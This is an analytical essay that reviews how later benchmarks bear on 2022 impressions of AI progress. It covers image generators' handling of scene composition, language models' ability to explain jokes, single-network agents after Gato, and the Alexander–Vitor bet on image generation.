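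General-purpose models do no better as judges of relations. Fu and colleagues asked five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the DALL-E 3 pictures. The models' ratings correlated with the human scores at between 0.43 and 0.56, while the scores from two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.91. All five models are now old, and current ones may judge better, but until someone has shown this for the test in question, human ratings are better evidence.

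### Which parts of the 2022 impression held

People were right in 2022 to think that DALL-E 2 produced high-quality images. Even Marcus and colleagues, who were not inclined to praise it, called the visual quality stunning and found that it followed instructions about style and viewpoint well. If a prompt named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew them all. When Swimmer963 gave it a list of eight things to put in a room, it consistently included at least seven. But people were wrong to think that it understood how the things in a scene were supposed to fit together.

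Much of that came true within a few years. By the time of DALL-E 3, simple relations between two ordinary objects mostly worked, and by 2025 colours and small numbers mostly did too. Spelling also improved. DALL-E 2 could reliably write little besides "STOP" on a stop sign. *LLaDA-Image* lists scores for GPT Image 1 of 0.956 and 0.619 out of 1 on the two parts of a test of long texts.

Some people had predicted this. Swimmer963 guessed that a somewhat larger model would learn to spell. A commenter on the post argued that nearly all the faults came from OpenAI's design, above all from CLIP's small, weak text encoder, and that known techniques would fix them. Google soon announced Imagen, which had a much larger text encoder, and the commenter counted it as support. Conwell and Ullman had seen the same failures as a qualitative gap between what DALL-E 2 had learned and what even infants seem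 to know, but the commenter's forecast turned out to be better on simple relations.

Negation has been harder to fix. In 2022, DALL-E 2 often gave the couple in the rain an umbrella because the prompt had mentioned one. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a review of how faithfully generators follow prompts, still describes models that ignore words like "no" and "without" and draw the excluded object. The benchmark *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) found that the problem persisted.

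Image generators also remain unreliable on difficult combinations. *GenOlympiad* (2026) collects prompts at the edge of what the leading generators can do. By its strict measure, the best of them, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100, and the original Nano Banana scored 5.5. The top score is close to DALL-E 2's 22.2%, but *GenOlympiad* is a harder test. Conwell and Ullman asked DALL-E 2 for images such as a box on a knife, while *GenOlympiad* uses prompts that are difficult even for systems that can draw that.

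The *GenOlympiad* results also depend on how the prompts are worded. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 with the original prompts and 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote them first. Another rewriting program made almost no difference. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites improved spatial reasoning very little, so unclear instructions don't seem to be the only problem there.

For timelines, the speed of improvement is probably more informative than the level in any one year. It was a mistake to read the gallery as proof that DALL-E 2 could compose reliably, or to read the 22% as a lasting limit on its successors. A gallery or a single test can't show a trend. The best evidence of one here comes from running the same set of prompts on two generators, with people counting the failures both times.

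## Tests of joke explanation since PaLM

Researchers have tested how well many models released after PaLM explain jokes. None of the studies below tested PaLM itself, so they are only indirect evidence about Google's claim that PaLM could explain new jokes.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses jokes that the model has not seen, since it might otherwise repeat an explanation from its training data. Someone should write a correct explanation of each joke before reading the model's answer, because a rater who reads a fluent explanation first may adopt it. The raters should not know whether a person or a model wrote each explanation. As in any systematic evaluation, the testers should choose the jokes in advance and count the failures.

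Raters also need a definition of "wrong". *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) proposes four checks for an explanation: it should rely only on the joke, its context and common sense that it spells out; explain why the joke works or fails; identify the true mechanism; and add no unsupported facts. If a model explained PaLM's whale joke by the absurdity of Google hiring a whale, it would add nothing false but would miss the mechanism, which is the double meaning of "pod".

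Explaining a joke is also a different task from recognising, ranking or writing one. Models can recognise many puns by their phrasing. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) found six stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", in a standard collection of puns and ordinary sentences. Of the 173 test items with one of these patterns, 171 were puns, so a model could classify nearly all of them correctly without understanding any.

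Ranking jokes by how funny they are depends partly on sharing the audience's taste. Writing a joke requires surprise, which a model can easily spoil even if it knows both meanings of a word. *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of the field, gives an example of what other researchers call a lazy pun: "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time."

The survey opens its discussion of explanation with a remark about PaLM by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman and colleagues argue that explanation is a stronger test than recognition because a model is very unlikely to explain a joke coherently by accident. That is true, but coherence alone is a weak test because a coherent explanation can still misidentify the joke.

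### Early tests on cartoons and puns

The best-known early benchmark, published by Hessel and colleagues in 2023, uses *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Models had to match a caption to its cartoon, pick the funnier of two captions and explain why a caption was funny. People chose the matching caption from five options 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

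For the explanation task, Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-4 five worked examples and asked judges to compare its explanations with human-written ones. The judges preferred the human explanation 68% of the time. Equally good explanations would have split the votes evenly, so people clearly wrote better ones. But the 68% isn't an error rate, because a judge can prefer one of two correct explanations, or one of two wrong ones.

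Also in 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting studied the jokes that ChatGPT kept repeating and its explanations of them. A memorized joke is a weak test of whether a model can explain jokes, because the model may have learned the explanation along with the joke.

*A good pun is its own reword* (2024) tested recognition, explanation and writing separately, on puns alone. Most models could find the word that carried the pun. They had more trouble naming the word it played on when the two sounded similar but were spelled differently, as in a joke about someone who swallowed food colouring and "dyed" (died) inside. Language models learn from written text, so they have to work out indirectly what words sound like.

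### Six hundred jokes of four kinds

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) is the broadest test of joke explanation so far. It uses four kinds of jokes, with 150 of each: puns on a word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that need only common sense, and popular Reddit jokes about news or celebrities. One of the researchers wrote a reference explanation for every joke, and three students checked the explanations.

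Eight models then explained each joke in about 100 words, with no worked examples. The models were the larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and a set of Llama models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers). A rater scored each of the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether what it stated was true) and for completeness (whether it covered everything a reader needed). An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

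GPT-4o did best overall on both accuracy and completeness, and the smaller R1-based model did worst. Completeness was generally lower than accuracy, so the models left out important details more often than they made things up. Nearly every model did best on puns that use one word with two meanings. Only GPT-4o had a fairly high success rate on puns that depend on sound, and most models struggled with topical jokes. Loakman and colleagues concluded that none of the eight models could reliably explain every kind of joke.

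They also estimated how each factor changed the odds of a good explanation. Their coefficients imply that the larger version of a model had about 5.5 times the odds of the smaller one, so if the smaller version succeeded half the time, the larger would succeed about 85% of the time. The odds for puns on one word were about 1.8 times those for sound-based puns, which were apparently the baseline. The odds were 0.60 times the baseline for common-sense Reddit jokes and 0.56 times for topical ones. The researchers emphasise the extra difficulty of topical jokes, but the last two figures are so close that it looks small in this analysis.

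The test meets some of the conditions for a fair test, since it has human reference explanations and counts errors, but the jokes were already public and the models had probably seen most of them. The researchers checked some of the jokes and rarely found an explanation online, which makes copying less likely. One researcher rated all 4,800 explanations, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which model wrote each one. Two students rated 320 of them again and agreed with the main rater about 80% of the time on whether an explanation was good or poor, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between large and small models is probably real.

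### One joke worked through

The paper discusses one topical joke in detail. The joke links teenagers to sales of Tide, an American laundry detergent, and to its Super Bowl advertisement. In 2018, teenagers dared one another online to eat Tide's toxic detergent capsules, and the joke treats this as a new market for snacks.

A full explanation has to mention the dare, since teenagers would otherwise have no reason to buy detergent as food. It must also explain that Super Bowl advertisements are famously expensive and that, in the joke, the dare raised sales enough to pay for one. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all identified the reference to the dare.

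GPT-4o Mini explained instead that teenagers are messy eaters, which would increase detergent sales. The story connects teenagers, food and laundry, accounts for the higher sales, and leads naturally to the expensive advertisement. Someone who needed the joke explained because they had never heard of the dare would probably accept this explanation.

Under the four criteria, the messy-eater explanation fails on mechanism and introduces an unsupported fact. It does give a reason why the joke might be funny, so a rater who judged only whether it sounded sensible might pass it. The explanations from the smaller Llama and Gemini models had a different flaw. They attributed the humour to absurdity and left out the dare, which made them hard to call false but no help in understanding the joke.

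PaLM's published explanations could have included mistakes like GPT-4o Mini's without most readers noticing, at least for jokes that depended on specialist knowledge. This is less of a problem for the whale joke because readers can check both meanings of "pod" themselves.

### Explanations of puns that do not exist

A request to explain a joke implies that there is one. Zangari and Marcuzzo tested whether models would detect when there wasn't one. They took 200 puns and ruined each in four ways by replacing the punning word. One original was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". The ruined versions replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick".

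Seven models had to decide whether each sentence contained a pun and, if so, usually to name the two words involved. GPT-4o did best overall. When the pun word was replaced with nonsense that sounded like it, as with "brag gone", GPT-4o correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences. Its best result was 59%, for replacements like "prolong". All the models rejected more than 80% of randomly generated sentences, so they mostly saw nonexistent puns in sentences that resembled puns.

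This is better evidence of a real weakness than Hofstadter's nonsense questions to GPT-3, because GPT-4o's prompt made clear that "no" was a possible answer. It defined puns, asked whether the text contained one and included three examples that did not. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models process the damaged word as if it were intact, or that training them to be agreeable makes them go along with the apparent joke. They note that nobody has tested whether giving a model examples of ruined puns first would fix the problem.

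Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the model claimed to find a meaning that the sentence did not support. In 50, it paired words that were not similar enough to make a pun. The researchers picked only wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how common such mistakes are overall.

The results were better for genuine puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 puns that were not in existing test sets, so that models were less likely to have memorised them. GPT-4o named an average of 1.5 of the two words in each pun, compared with 1.6 for an older collection. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of its success, although some of the 128 puns came from websites and GPT-4o may have seen them before.

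### Cartoon captions and reasoning models

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, in which models receive written descriptions of about 300 cartoons with their captions and must explain each joke in under 200 words. For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must include, 499 in all. In one cartoon, a politician in a forest tells an audience of animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has a double meaning here.

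OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, included 87.5% of the required facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each included about 80%. Of the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 included 60% and GPT-4o 43%. The researchers selected these facts because models had missed them, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection.

GPT-4o graded the answers. Narad and colleagues compared its grades with 300 human ones and found 92% agreement. It wrongly passed about 15% of the answers that people had failed, and wrongly failed 6.5% of those that people had passed. Because most of the answers were right, these rates imply about 16 wrongful fails and only 8 wrongful passes among the 300, which conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that HumorBench scores are upper bounds. If the same rates hold throughout the benchmark, o3's true score would be about 92% overall and 57%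 on the hard set.

The scores are also generous because markers were told to ignore extra details, so an explanation can include every required fact and still contain a false one. GPT-4o Mini, which mentioned messy eaters instead of the dare, would lose the point for the dare, but a model that mentioned both would lose nothing.

Some failures may also be less serious than they look. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help carrying the groceries. Only 40% of models stated that the swimmer is the groceries, but a person might also leave this out because it is so obvious. Narad and colleagues are surprised that models miss points people find easy, but they give no score for people on the same task, so it is hard to tell.

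Reasoning models generally did better than comparable models that weren't trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could think briefly first, but did worse when allowed to think longer. A version of R1 that had learned to reason only on technical problems, such as mathematics, did nearly as well on the cartoons as the full R1.

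The R1-based models did poorly in the 600-joke study, which seems to conflict with this result, but they were much smaller Llama models trained on R1's output. Many of the jokes also depended on knowing about a particular event. Extra reasoning can help a model work out why a weasel would ask for votes, but it can't make up for never having learned about the Tide dare.

HumorBench rankings also closely followed rankings on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with a correlation of 0.94 excluding OpenAI's reasoning models. The reported significance level suggests that only six models remained, so the exact figure is unreliable. If the link is real, a forecaster who has already shortened their timeline because of progress on reasoning tests should treat better joke explanations as mostly the same evidence.

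### What the 2026 studies measured

No one appears to have published a scored test of written joke explanations by the leading models of 2026. Most humour studies from that year test something else.

*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on existing benchmarks. On the *New Yorker* matching task, GPT-4o chose the right caption 82.3% of the time, compared with 94% for people. On multiple-choice questions about memes, the best model scored 60.4% and people scored 81.9%. Most of the models were small enough for researchers to run themselves, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how far the best current models are behind people.

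*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prefer the same jokes as people. The models played *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players choose the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. They picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds. Picking at random would have matched people in 10% of rounds, and always picking the most popular card in 19%. The models agreed with one another more often than with people, in 21% to 45% of rounds.

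This result may not show a failure to understand humour, because people also disagree about what is funny. The data don't show how often two people would pick the same card, so nobody knows what score a model with an ordinary sense of humour would get. A model could also explain all ten cards correctly and still prefer a different one.

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) compared jokes written by nine models, using other language models as judges. A small model trained specifically for humour did about as well as far larger ones. *HumorGen* (2026) includes examples in which models that reasoned before writing found a comic angle, then spoiled the joke by explaining it. That habit would help on a test of joke explanation, which is one reason not to infer skill at writing jokes from skill at explaining them, or the reverse.

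### How general PaLM's ability probably was

Google's examples could have been early signs of a general ability to explain jokes, or of a narrower ability to explain wordplay. The whale joke hardly helps to tell which, because it is a pun on one word with two meanings. Nearly all the models in the 600-joke study explained this kind of joke better than the other three kinds, so a model that could explain few other jokes might well have explained this one.

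PaLM's explanations of the other published jokes are somewhat better evidence of breadth. The joke about the intern's code is not a pun, and explaining it requires some idea of how people behave at work. But without a count of failures, a few such successes don't rule out a low success rate on jokes that don't depend on wordplay.

The later tests make it unlikely that PaLM could reliably explain jokes in general in 2022. Models released two years later still could not reliably explain all four kinds of joke, and PaLM is unlikely to have been better than all of them. Its size is not strong evidence that it was better, because by 2024 labs had learned to train smaller models more effectively. Most plausibly, PaLM could explain some jokes, probably simple puns most reliably, and broader competence came with later models such as GPT-4o and o3.

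Forecasters who took the whale joke as a sign that language models would get much better at explaining humour were therefore right about the direction. Those who thought PaLM could already explain jokes in general had too little evidence, and were probably wrong. It is also uncertain how quickly the ability improved after PaLM, because there is no PaLM score on any of these tests to compare with later models' scores.

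## Single-network agents since Gato

A forecaster who saw Gato as a step towards general AI could draw three conclusions from it: one network can hold many skills, training on many tasks helps with new ones, and making the network larger will add the abilities it still lacks. Later work clearly supports the first. Training on many tasks helps with new tasks closely related to those, but results for unrelated tasks are mixed. There is little evidence that a larger Gato would have been enough, since some of the biggest gains came from changes to how researchers trained these agents.

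### An open copy of Gato

DeepMind did not release Gato's training data, so outsiders could not rerun the experiment. The closest thing to a replication is JAT, the model presented in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024). JAT plays Atari games, controls simulated robots, captions images and continues text with a single set of weights. It is about a sixth of Gato's size, and training took nine days on eight GPUs.

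JAT averaged 31.1% of the expert's score on Atari, compared with Gato's 30.9%. It scored 86.2% on BabyAI (Gato 93.2%) and 62.8% on Meta-World (Gato 87.0%). Gallouédec and colleagues didn't have Gato's reference scores and used those of their own experts, so they advise great caution with these comparisons. An expert's score can also be far below what other agents have achieved. In Asterix, their expert scored about 3,700 points, while an agent from 2019 scored about 999,000.

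These results confirm that even a fairly small network can learn many control tasks. They don't show whether the tasks helped one another, because Gallouédec and colleagues tested JAT only on tasks it was trained on and did not train separate networks on single domains for comparison. JAT learned BabyAI quickly, and they suspect that BabyAI's similar tasks reinforced each other, but they did not prove this. They wrote that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer from one domain to another.

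JAT generated poor text. Given the words "My favorite book is", it continued with "a book by the author of the book." The researchers chose this example to show JAT's basic abilities, so its typical output was probably no better.

### RoboCat and the need for demonstrations

DeepMind's successor to Gato, RoboCat (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), uses Gato's architecture and the same number of parameters, 1.18 billion, but was trained only to handle objects with robot arms. It receives a picture of the desired result, such as an apple in a bowl, and tries to achieve that result.

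A second network of the same size trained on only part of the data, with 23 tasks held out to test generalisation. Without further training, it could stack a blue block on a green one with one simulated arm but not with another. It never succeeded at the same task on a real robot, or at lifting a gear with a three-fingered hand that was not in its training data.

RoboCat learned much better from demonstrations than Gato did. After the same 500 demonstrations, RoboCat stacked the blue block on the green one in 88% of attempts on the real robot, and Gato did so in 60%. All of RoboCat's training had been on manipulation, while most of Gato's had not, which suggests that relevant experience helps more than broad experience. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Gato had not practised with those blocks before. On a version of the stacking test that allows practice with the test shapes,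 RoboCat succeeded 80% of the time, Gato 78% and a specialist system 79%.

Bousmalis and colleagues also compared RoboCat with networks trained on large collections of images but not on robot data. They tried 59 of these, kept the best two and trained them on one task at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, these networks did very poorly, while RoboCat usually did well with 500. The full RoboCat also beat the version with less training data on the tasks that version was trained on. Practice on some tasks therefore improved performance on others (positive transfer), but all the tasks involved a robot arm moving objects on a table.

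In 2022, a commenter on LessWrong predicted that demonstrations would supply most of the intelligence in a larger Gato. RoboCat mostly fits that prediction, since it needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for nearly every new skill on a real robot. Even with 1,000, it succeeded only 13% of the time at fitting wooden shapes into matching holes. However, once RoboCat had partly learned a task, it could practise by itself and generate training data for the next version, which reduced the human help needed per skill.

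### Picking up objects in unfamiliar houses

Szot, Mazoure and colleagues at Apple and Georgia Tech trained the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) on a range of domains closer to Gato's (*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, 2024). They started with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, trained it on 2.2 million recorded episodes of robots, video games, navigation and phone apps, and then let it learn by trial and error in three of the domains.

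GEA's best-known result is a success rate of 83% on a picking task in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. The robot starts up to two metres from an object, drives to it and picks it up. The test houses were not in the training data, but GEA had learned from 50,000 demonstrations of the same task. Trial-and-error training then raised its success rate from 60.5% to 83%.

The comparisons make the result more impressive. The program that produced the demonstrations had the object's exact position and succeeded 81% of the time, while GEA had to work from camera images. An earlier model that also used images, but learned only by imitation, succeeded 29% of the time.

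None of GEA's other tests involved an entirely new kind of task either. They introduced new object positions, backgrounds, houses or instruction wording, except for Atari, where nothing was new. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions) usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with new camera angles and starting positions. GEA's 90% on CALVIN, a simulated robot-arm test, was for new backgrounds and instructions, so it may overstate how well GEA would handle other changes.

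GEA's 57% score on phone apps is the share of individual steps it got right. If errors were independent, it would complete a five-step task about 6% of the time.

### Whether unrelated tasks help one another

Szot and colleagues tested transfer between domains directly by training a smaller version of GEA, with 0.5 billion parameters, on either all the domains or just one. They also trained a network with the same design from scratch, without the earlier training on text and images.

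| Score (%) | Habitat picking | CALVIN robot arm | Procgen games | Phone steps | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| All domains, average of three further runs | 49.5 | 43.8 | 27.2 | 49.2 | 81.7 |
| Only the domain tested | 54.5 | 35.5 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 82.1 |
| All domains, no earlier text and image training | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

Szot and colleagues conclude from the first and third rows that training on all the domains helped in every one. But four of the five gains are under three points. They also did further runs to check for random variation, and on Habitat and BabyAI the average of those runs is below the single-domain score. Only the gain on CALVIN is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

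Training on two domains at a time also gave mixed results. Performance on CALVIN and Procgen improved greatly with data from other domains, while performance on Habitat picking and BabyAI often got worse. The full-size GEA showed some interference too, as its Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7 after trial-and-error practice in three other domains.

In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case of harm from mixing training data. A model trained on both phone control and a simulated robot arm succeeded with the arm 50.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a model trained on the arm alone. On the harder of two versions of a phone test, mixing the data lowered the score from 73.8% to 64.7%.

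Yang and colleagues then measured how each kind of data changed the network. The changes were fairly similar in the early layers, which process the image and the instruction, and much less similar in the later ones, which produce the action. They therefore shared the first eight layers across all tasks and gave each kind of task its own later layers. The scores rose to 69.5% with the arm and 77.5% on the phone test, better than separate training. This suggests that unrelated tasks can share the layers that process scenes and instructions even when their actions conflict. However, OmniActor is therefore only partly a single network, and the kind of task has to be known in advance.

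Transfer is easier to find when the tasks are more alike. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) pooled data from several agents that acted in the same BabyAI grid world but could take different actions. Pooling improved task completion by up to 42% over training on one agent's data.

### Unfamiliar tasks in later tests

Robots still do badly in recent tests that require new combinations of steps. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared four methods of training a simulated robot on human demonstrations of 300 tasks. The robots then attempted multi-step tasks outside those 300, without further training. The best method succeeded 4.4% of the time and the worst 0.7%. The developers regard any success as a sign of generalisation, which is reasonable for a research result, but a robot that fails more than 95% of the time is far from a general worker.

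In *RoboLab* (2026), a set of 120 simulated tasks, general robot policies also had low overall success rates. Most did worse with more objects in the scene, and they struggled with tasks that needed several steps. Some attempts made partial progress without finishing, so the success rate alone understates what the policies could do.

Scores also depend heavily on which test researchers choose. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) gave four general robot models 50 demonstrations per task. The models averaged 94% to 98% on LIBERO, a popular benchmark, but only 36% to 50% on another, RoboCasa. A developer who published only the LIBERO scores would give readers much too favourable an impression, even if they counted every attempt.

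*REGENT* (2024) tested JAT-type models in Atari and Meta-World environments that they had not trained on. The paper's own agent, also called REGENT, looks up the most similar moments in a few demonstrations of the new environment before it acts. In every new environment, it did better than JAT models that had received further training there. In the new Meta-World environments, JAT with the same kind of lookup and no retraining also did better than JAT with further training. In these tests, making good use of a few relevant examples therefore helped more than further training a network that had already learned many tasks.

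Tests on real robots are slower than simulations and usually smaller. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in more than 800 attempts, which took over 20 hours, but tried each task variant only once per model. Simulations allow far more attempts but leave out some of the difficulties of real hardware, so neither kind of test settles how well a robot would work in an ordinary home.

### Pretrained models and the role of scale

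Gato learned everything from scratch. Most later general agents start from a pretrained model, one already trained on huge collections of text, images or both. Hoepner and colleagues describe the cost of training from scratch as a bottleneck and cite RT-2, a 2023 Google robot model, as an example of the newer approach.

In the last row of the GEA table, removing pretraining cut success at Habitat picking from 57% to 9%, a far larger effect than adding or removing other control domains had. Pretraining on images seems to have been especially important. The model reached 34.5% with only its image-processing part pretrained and 9.5% with only its language part pretrained.

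This is strong evidence of transfer between very different kinds of data. DeepMind had found little such transfer in Gato. GEA's base model had learned from far more text and images than Gato had, and that knowledge carried over to controlling robots and playing games.

Like Gato, GEA and OmniActor turn images, instructions and actions into sequences for one model to continue. Both reuse rare entries in a language model's vocabulary as codes for robot movements. Unlike Gato, they get most of their general knowledge from a pretrained model, and recorded tasks teach them how to act on it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, goes further and treats large language models as implicit generalist agents, because their training text describes so many actions and consequences that learning to predict it also teaches them something about how to act. Zhu still lists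 generalising from one robot body to another as an open challenge.

Size helps, but the training method can matter more. The 364-million-parameter RoboCat stacked blocks about as well as the full version but was much worse at building towers, and GEA improved with larger base models. However, trial-and-error training raised the 0.5-billion-parameter GEA from 57% to 83% at Habitat picking, while the 7-billion-parameter version, trained on more data but without trial and error, reached only 60.5%.

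No one appears to have published a much larger Gato trained from scratch on the same mixture, so de Freitas's claim that "it's all about scale now" has had no direct test. Pretraining on much of the internet is arguably a form of scale, and he had also asked for better memory and more kinds of data, so on a broad reading he was partly right. Gato's successors give little support to the narrower claim that it needed only more parameters, because their developers also changed the data, the starting point and the way the agents learned.

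### What the number of tasks predicted

RoboCat's task count, like Gato's, includes many similar tasks. Of the 240 it trained on, 162 consisted of stacking one object on another with different arms, shapes or colours. The simulated robots in *RoboCasa365* practised 300 tasks and still failed at almost every new multi-step one. *X2Real* (2026) argues that tests of general robots must measure both the range of their skills and how well they cope with unfamiliar objects, places and instructions, and that an average over a few fixed tasks cannot show either.

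The task count was a good measure of how many skills one network could store but a poor predictor of general ability. Training on more tasks made RoboCat better at similar ones, so a higher count is some evidence of ability on new tasks that resemble the old ones. To predict performance on less familiar tasks, a forecaster needs the success rate on held-out tasks, a description of what was new about them, and the number of demonstrations the agent needed first.

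DeepMind's experiments with four held-out tasks provided a little of that evidence in 2022, and the later results from RoboCat, GEA and OmniActor on control tasks were similar. DeepMind's experiments did not show how much pretraining on text and images would help. On that point, PaLM's steady improvement with size was probably a better guide to later agents than Gato's list of 604 tasks.

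## Bets and forecasts with terms fixed in advance

In 2021 and 2022, a few people recorded exactly what they expected AI systems to do and by what date. Two of these records, a $100 bet and a forecasting contest, cover abilities that people were arguing about in spring 2022. The bet was on whether image generators would learn to draw scenes as described. Its winner was right about where they were heading but expected them to get there much sooner than they did. The contest was to predict AI systems' scores on tests of maths and general knowledge, and the forecasters expected far slower progress than occurred.

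Fixing the prompts and the number of attempts before anyone sees a picture makes it harder to show only the best results. If the parties also promise to announce the result either way, the public hears about failures as well as successes, and anyone can work out how likely a good or a poor image generator was to win.

Fixing the terms in advance also makes it harder to move the standard afterwards. Without fixed terms, an admirer can overlook a missing detail, and a sceptic can respond to every success by asking for something harder. But someone still has to judge whether a result meets the terms, such as whether an orange ball counts as red, and this caused most of the trouble in the bet.

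### The wager of June 2022

In *A guide to asking robots to design* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described trying to get stained-glass designs from DALL-E 2. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, one result was half woman and half raven. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away "with a few months of future research".

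A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. In Vitor's view, the errors showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. Vitor offered to bet, and Alexander proposed terms. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best image generator of the day, chosen by Alexander, five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library and, on her shoulder, a raven that has a key in its mouth
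- in oils, a man who is looking at a cat in a top hat inside a factory
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
- as pixel art, a farmer who is holding a red basketball inside a cathedral

The generator would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog whatever it was.

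The stake was almost certainly $100. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) quotes the bet's terms, which give that figure, and he asked Vitor for the same amount at the end. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later judged some of the pictures, gave Alexander's prize as $3,000.

These terms test whether an ability exists much more than whether it is reliable. A generator that draws each scene correctly 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a prompt, and so about an even chance of winning by succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. A win would still be better evidence than a gallery of three good pictures, because the developer could not choose the prompts.

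### A victory claimed after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won, based on his own scoring of four image generators. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none of the five prompts, Google's Parti passed two, and Google's Imagen passed three (the cat, the llama and the basketball). Parti drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh picture, which didn't count. A gallery could have included that picture and left out the ten failures before it.

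Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, which made the farmer harder to judge. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", giving Imagen the benefit of the doubt because the original bet had not asked for a robot. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, giving it no credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

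After commenters objected, Surge asked ten of its raters to judge each Imagen picture. Only the cat clearly passed, with nine raters accepting the best picture. The raters split five to five on the llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

Surge also showed people the pictures and asked them to guess the prompts. Conwell and Ullman had suggested this kind of check for DALL-E 2. None of the guesses Surge published mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral.

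In another comparison, 20 raters judged pictures from Imagen and DALL-E without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, including the farmer. Alexander had scored Imagen three and DALL-E 2 zero, so his scores showed a larger gap between the models than the blind raters' preferences did.

Surge concluded that the bet should stay open, and Alexander agreed to wait until June 2025. In his announcement, he had written that the result fitted a general pattern of AI progressing faster than expected, and that it made him more certain that scale and ordinary progress could solve very hard problems. The test provided much less evidence for those conclusions once the count fell from three prompts to one.

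Allowing early claims also gives the claimant extra chances to win. The terms call for one test on one day, but someone who can claim victory whenever a generator seems good enough gets a new attempt with every release and needs only one lenient judgment to win.

### One prompt short

In January 2024, Surge tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney on the same five prompts. Each model made ten pictures per prompt, and five raters judged them. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures was right. Surge reported that DALL-E 3 got nine of ten pictures right for the cat prompt, two of ten for the farmer prompt, and none for the other three. It therefore passed on two prompts, one fewer than it needed to win.

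Under the bet's terms, two correct pictures out of ten count the same as nine, but at a 20% success rate per picture, all ten pictures of the farmer would be wrong about one time in nine. Ten failures also don't show that a generator can never draw a scene. If DALL-E 3 had a 2% chance of success per picture on the raven, the llama and the fox, it would get at least one of those 30 pictures right about 45% of the time. That would be enough to win if the cat and the farmer passed again.

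Two of the fox pictures came close to matching the prompt. Surge again asked people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe them. In one picture, they saw a fox in lipstick floating in front of the astronaut, not held by him. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but people thought the red patch at its mouth was a tongue or a cherry. Their descriptions support Surge's strict verdict, which angered many people who had bet on the outcome.

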